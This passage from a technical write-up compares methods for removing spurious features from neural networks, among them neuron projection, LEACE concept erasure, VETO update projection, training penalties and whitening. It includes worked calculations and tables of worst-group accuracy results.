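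Mutually orthogonal neurons can still mix the classes. The vectors μ1 + μ2 and μ1 − μ2 have inner product 1 − 1 = 0, yet each lies exactly halfway between the two classes' axes. Suppose the positive neurons are ±(μ1 + μ2) and the negative ones are ±(μ1 − μ2). With x₁ and x₂ for the input's coordinates along μ1 and μ2, the network computes

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|,

which has the same sign as x₁x₂. The output is zero at all four cluster means, and the decision boundary runs through the middle of every cluster. On Gaussian clusters the network is right half the time (own calculation).

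The penalty can't detect this because it depends only on the neurons' inner products with each other, which don't change when all the neurons rotate together. With weights of length 1, the penalty is 4 for both the ideal four-neuron network and the useless network above, which is the ideal one turned by 45 degrees. Turning it another 45 degrees puts the positive neurons on the μ2 axis, which misclassifies every cluster but leaves the penalty at 4 (own calculation). The ideal network's penalty isn't zero because +μ1 and −μ1 point in opposite directions, so the penalty discourages the mirror-image pairs that the task requires.

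### Projecting each neuron off the other class's axis

The direct remedy treats the two groups of neurons differently:

- for a positive neuron, w ← w − ⟨w, μ2⟩ μ2;
- for a negative neuron, w ← w − ⟨w, μ1⟩ μ1.

In the network with μ1 + 100μ2, this rule turns the positive neurons into μ1 and −μ1 and leaves the negative ones unchanged, which gives the ideal classifier. It also fixes the equal-length variant, which misclassified all four clusters. The rule could shorten training too. In the simplified network with tight clusters, the output is zero everywhere after the first gradient step, but projecting the neurons right after that step gives every cluster mean a margin of α/32 (own calculation).

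But the rule requires knowing both axes and which class each belongs to. With that information, one can write down the classifier |⟨μ1, x⟩| − |⟨μ2, x⟩| without training. The axes can't be found from the class averages, because +μ1 cancels −μ1 and +μ2 cancels −μ2, so both classes average to zero.

Projection can also break a working network if it has biases. In one of the two-neuron solutions found by Theiss and colleagues, the negative neuron lies along μ1. Removing its μ1 component makes the neuron's output constant, and the network then mislabels −μ1 (own calculation).

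### Deleting the direction from the inputs

Deleting μ2 from the data, x ← x − ⟨x, μ2⟩ μ2, looks like the same operation. But since

⟨w, x − ⟨x, μ2⟩ μ2⟩ = ⟨w − ⟨w, μ2⟩ μ2, x⟩,

it is equivalent to projecting every neuron off μ2, including the negative neurons, which need that direction to recognise their own class. For the contaminated network, the outputs are as follows (own calculation):

| Intervention | Output at ±μ1 | Output at ±μ2 | Clusters classified correctly |
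|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 | two |
| Each neuron projected according to its class | 1 | −1 | all four |
| μ2 deleted from the inputs | 1 | 0 | two, with a tie on the others |

Retraining doesn't fix the last row. In the plane of the means, both negative clusters collapse onto the origin, where a bias-free network always outputs zero. Noise spreads their examples slightly along the μ1 axis in both directions. A bias-free network gives all points on a ray from the origin the same label, so one that labels +μ1 and −μ1 correctly also labels nearly all of the collapsed negative examples +1.

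Adding a single output bias solves the problem, since |x₁| − ½ easily separates the clusters. In many dimensions, even a bias-free network could compare |x₁| with the size of the remaining noise (own observation). The deletion therefore leaves enough information to tell the classes apart, but a bias-free network can't use it in the plane.

### Erasing a concept from a trained network

In real networks, researchers usually delete the direction from an internal representation, then fit a new linear classifier on what is left. The standard measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples that share a true label and a spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark, the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background.

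*LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method that guarantees no linear classifier can predict the unwanted concept from the edited representation, a property called linear guardedness. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the concept. LEACE meets this condition while changing the representation as little as possible, but it needs examples labelled with the concept.

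The smallest change that erases a concept is often not an orthogonal projection. In the paper's example, X₁ and Z are independent and each equal to ±1, the representation is (X₁, X₁ + Z), and Z is the concept to erase. Setting the second coordinate to zero, which is an orthogonal projection, erases Z with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing that coordinate with X₁ also erases Z, with a change of only 1.

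Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, show how badly erasure can go. They took features from a frozen image network, or a frozen language model for text, removed the unwanted concept and measured worst-group accuracy on the original task:

| Data set | No erasure | LEACE | Disentangling first, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
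| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| Bias in Bios (biographies) | 78.8% | 59.5% | 81.6% |
| DIAL (tweets) | 39.2% | 50.5% | 58.0% |

The last column adds a learned transformation that reduces the overlap between task and concept before the erasure. Overlap means how much harder one becomes to predict after erasing the other. This step needs labels for the task and the concept.

A small model suggests why overlap does so much damage (own calculation). Let the representation be y·u + s·v plus noise, where y = ±1 is the label, s = ±1 is the spurious attribute, and u and v are orthogonal directions of length 1. The two labels are equally common, and the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of the representation with s is then not v but 0.9u + v. Erasing that direction removes much of the useful signal too, although u and v are at right angles.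 The only score left for a linear classifier is y − 0.9s, plus noise:

- where the attribute agrees with the label, the signal shrinks to 0.1;
- where it disagrees, the signal grows to 1.9.

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction, accuracy is about 56% on the first group, which makes up 95% of the data. If one label is much rarer, a refitted classifier will tend to give these ambiguous examples the more common label, and accuracy on the rare class can drop far below 50%.

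Comparing examples with the same label avoids the tilt. Within a class, the averages for the two attribute values differ by exactly 2v. Removing v leaves every example with a signal of 1, and accuracy is 98%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept globally from erasing it within each class in this way.

Another approach is to protect the useful direction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, construct a slanted projection that removes the concept but leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. The method needs both the concept and task labels, and it fails if the two directions coincide after whitening, a rescaling that gives the data equal variance in every direction. Its usefulness is also limited, because they prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes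 the same predictions after any two projections that delete the same direction. On Waterbirds, Pont and Garth found the same 13.7% for this method as for LEACE.

The choice matters more when nobody refits the last layer. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters edited the language model Llama 2 7B to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". Before the edit, one unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and one unit of factual score multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE and the new projection both brought the stereotype multiplier below 1. The factual multiplier fell to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with the new projection, so the new projection did not keep the model's behaviour constant even though it protects the covariance.

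Removal helps in some settings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. It identified those concepts from text descriptions, which may have avoided some of the tilt. But *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) found that a plain orthogonal projection brought only limited gains for the same kind of model, and that adding a calibration step worked much better.

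How much of a feature to remove is also a choice. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakens a feature gradually and finds that worst-group accuracy falls again past a certain point, because a group that relied on the feature becomes the new worst group.

All of these linear methods also miss concepts that a representation encodes nonlinearly. In the extreme case of XOR data, the covariance between x and the label is zero, so LEACE would erase nothing, yet four ReLU neurons can compute the label from x (own calculation). *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that strong erasure of such concepts often neutralises a large subspace, which can make the representation less useful.

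### Keeping the direction out of the updates

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) intervene during training in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, first discarding every question that the original model could reliably answer without the video. Ordinary fine-tuning still taught the models to answer many of the remaining questions from the text alone.

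Their method, VETO, first runs the original model on the text without the video and records the main directions of activity in each layer. After every training step, it removes the part of the weight update that lies along those directions. The original weights can still respond to them, so the model keeps what it had already learned about text. This avoids the problem with deleting μ2 from the inputs, which stops every neuron from responding to that direction.

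For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results were as follows. The last column is the gain over the original model when the video is missing, so a high number indicates a shortcut:

| Training | Accuracy with video | Gain in accuracy without video (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 30.5 |
| Projection at every step | 89.2% | 6.0 |
| Projection at the start only | 88.7% | 30.0 |
| Projection after training only | 82.4% | 2.4 |
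| Random directions, every step | 89.6% | 30.4 |

Projecting once at the start fails because later updates reintroduce the direction. The XOR network would have the same problem, since its first gradient step is much larger than its starting weights. Projecting only at the end loses seven points, because by then the model relies on what it learned along those directions. Projecting at every step loses 0.4 points.

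On Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and question formats, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy at the original 61.1%, while VETO raised it to 64.3%. This is good evidence that the shortcut was keeping the model from learning something useful. Shin and colleagues don't measure worst-group accuracy, so these results can't be compared directly with those for Waterbirds. VETO needs no attribute labels, but someone must know which part of the input carries the shortcut and be able to present it alone. It also blocks any legitimate new use of the text along the same directions.

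### Penalties during training

A softer option is to add an orthogonality penalty to the loss. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested one in *BiasFlow*. Their penalty is the squared cosine between two directions in the network's representation, one joining the averages of the two classes and the other joining the averages of the two attribute values. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, worst-group accuracy was 38.3% without the penalty and 37.8% with it, in a single run. A different penalty, which pulls together the averages of the two attribute groups within each class, raised it to 61.1%. When added to one reweighting method, the orthogonality penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 62.8%, while the within-class penalty raised it to 82.8%.

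Deng and colleagues explain that the orthogonality penalty leaves the attribute information within each class intact. The penalty has a further problem in the small model above (own calculation). When label and attribute have a correlation of 0.9, the two measured directions are u + 0.9v and 0.9u + v. Their cosine is 0.994 even though u and v are exactly orthogonal, so a penalty on the angle between averages can penalize the arrangement it is meant to produce. If u and v keep equal lengths, the penalty reaches zero only when they point in almost opposite directions, and the useful and spurious signals then nearly cancel in most examples.

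Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, measure the spurious direction within each class. They penalise the final classifier for aligning with it and reward alignment with the useful direction, on top of a loss that concentrates on the worst group. Their full method and the within-class penalty of Deng and colleagues compare with ordinary training as follows:

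| Study and data set | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, Waterbirds | 79.0% → 83.2% | 91.2% → 94.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, UrbanCars | 56.7% → 82.7% | 97.5% → 96.4% |
| Park, Kim and colleagues, Waterbirds | 69.1% → 91.2% | 84.1% → 92.1% |
| Park, Kim and colleagues, CelebA | 62.6% → 91.4% | 95.1% → 92.7% |

Ordinary accuracy falls by at most 2.4 points, and on Waterbirds it rises. Most of the improvement in the last two rows probably comes from the worst-group loss, not the alignment penalty. On coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 10.1% with ordinary training and 70.7% with the worst-group loss alone. Adding only the penalty on the spurious direction raised it to 71.6%, and adding the reward as well raised it to 72.8%.

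Both methods use attribute labels for the training examples, although Park, Kim and colleagues also got good results with groups that another algorithm inferred. Removing a feature also makes correlated features harder to detect. After Deng and colleagues suppressed gender in the CelebA network, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting lipstick from the same representation fell from 89.2% to 76.6%. Accuracy for narrow eyes, which are almost uncorrelated with gender, stayed at 85.3%.

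The effect can also fade after the penalty is removed. Averaged over three runs on CelebA, the within-class penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 54.6%. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training, accuracy was 40.9% for the network first trained without the penalty and 42.6% for the one trained with it. The shortcut still lowered the training loss, and gradient descent largely restored it.

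### A method that needs no list of suspects

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require identifying the spurious feature. A linear classifier trained for a large margin relies more on directions in which the data vary a lot, because small weights are enough there. Spurious features often lie in such directions. Whitening the representation before fitting the classifier removes this advantage, and it improved worst-group accuracy on standard image benchmarks without any attribute labels.

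The method relies on the spurious feature having the large variance. In the tight XOR clusters of Frei and colleagues, the useful directions, μ1 and μ2, are the ones with high variance. Whitening such data in 1,000 dimensions would reduce the cluster mean's share of an example's squared length to about 0.2%, the same as in Glasgow's much harder version of the problem (own calculation).
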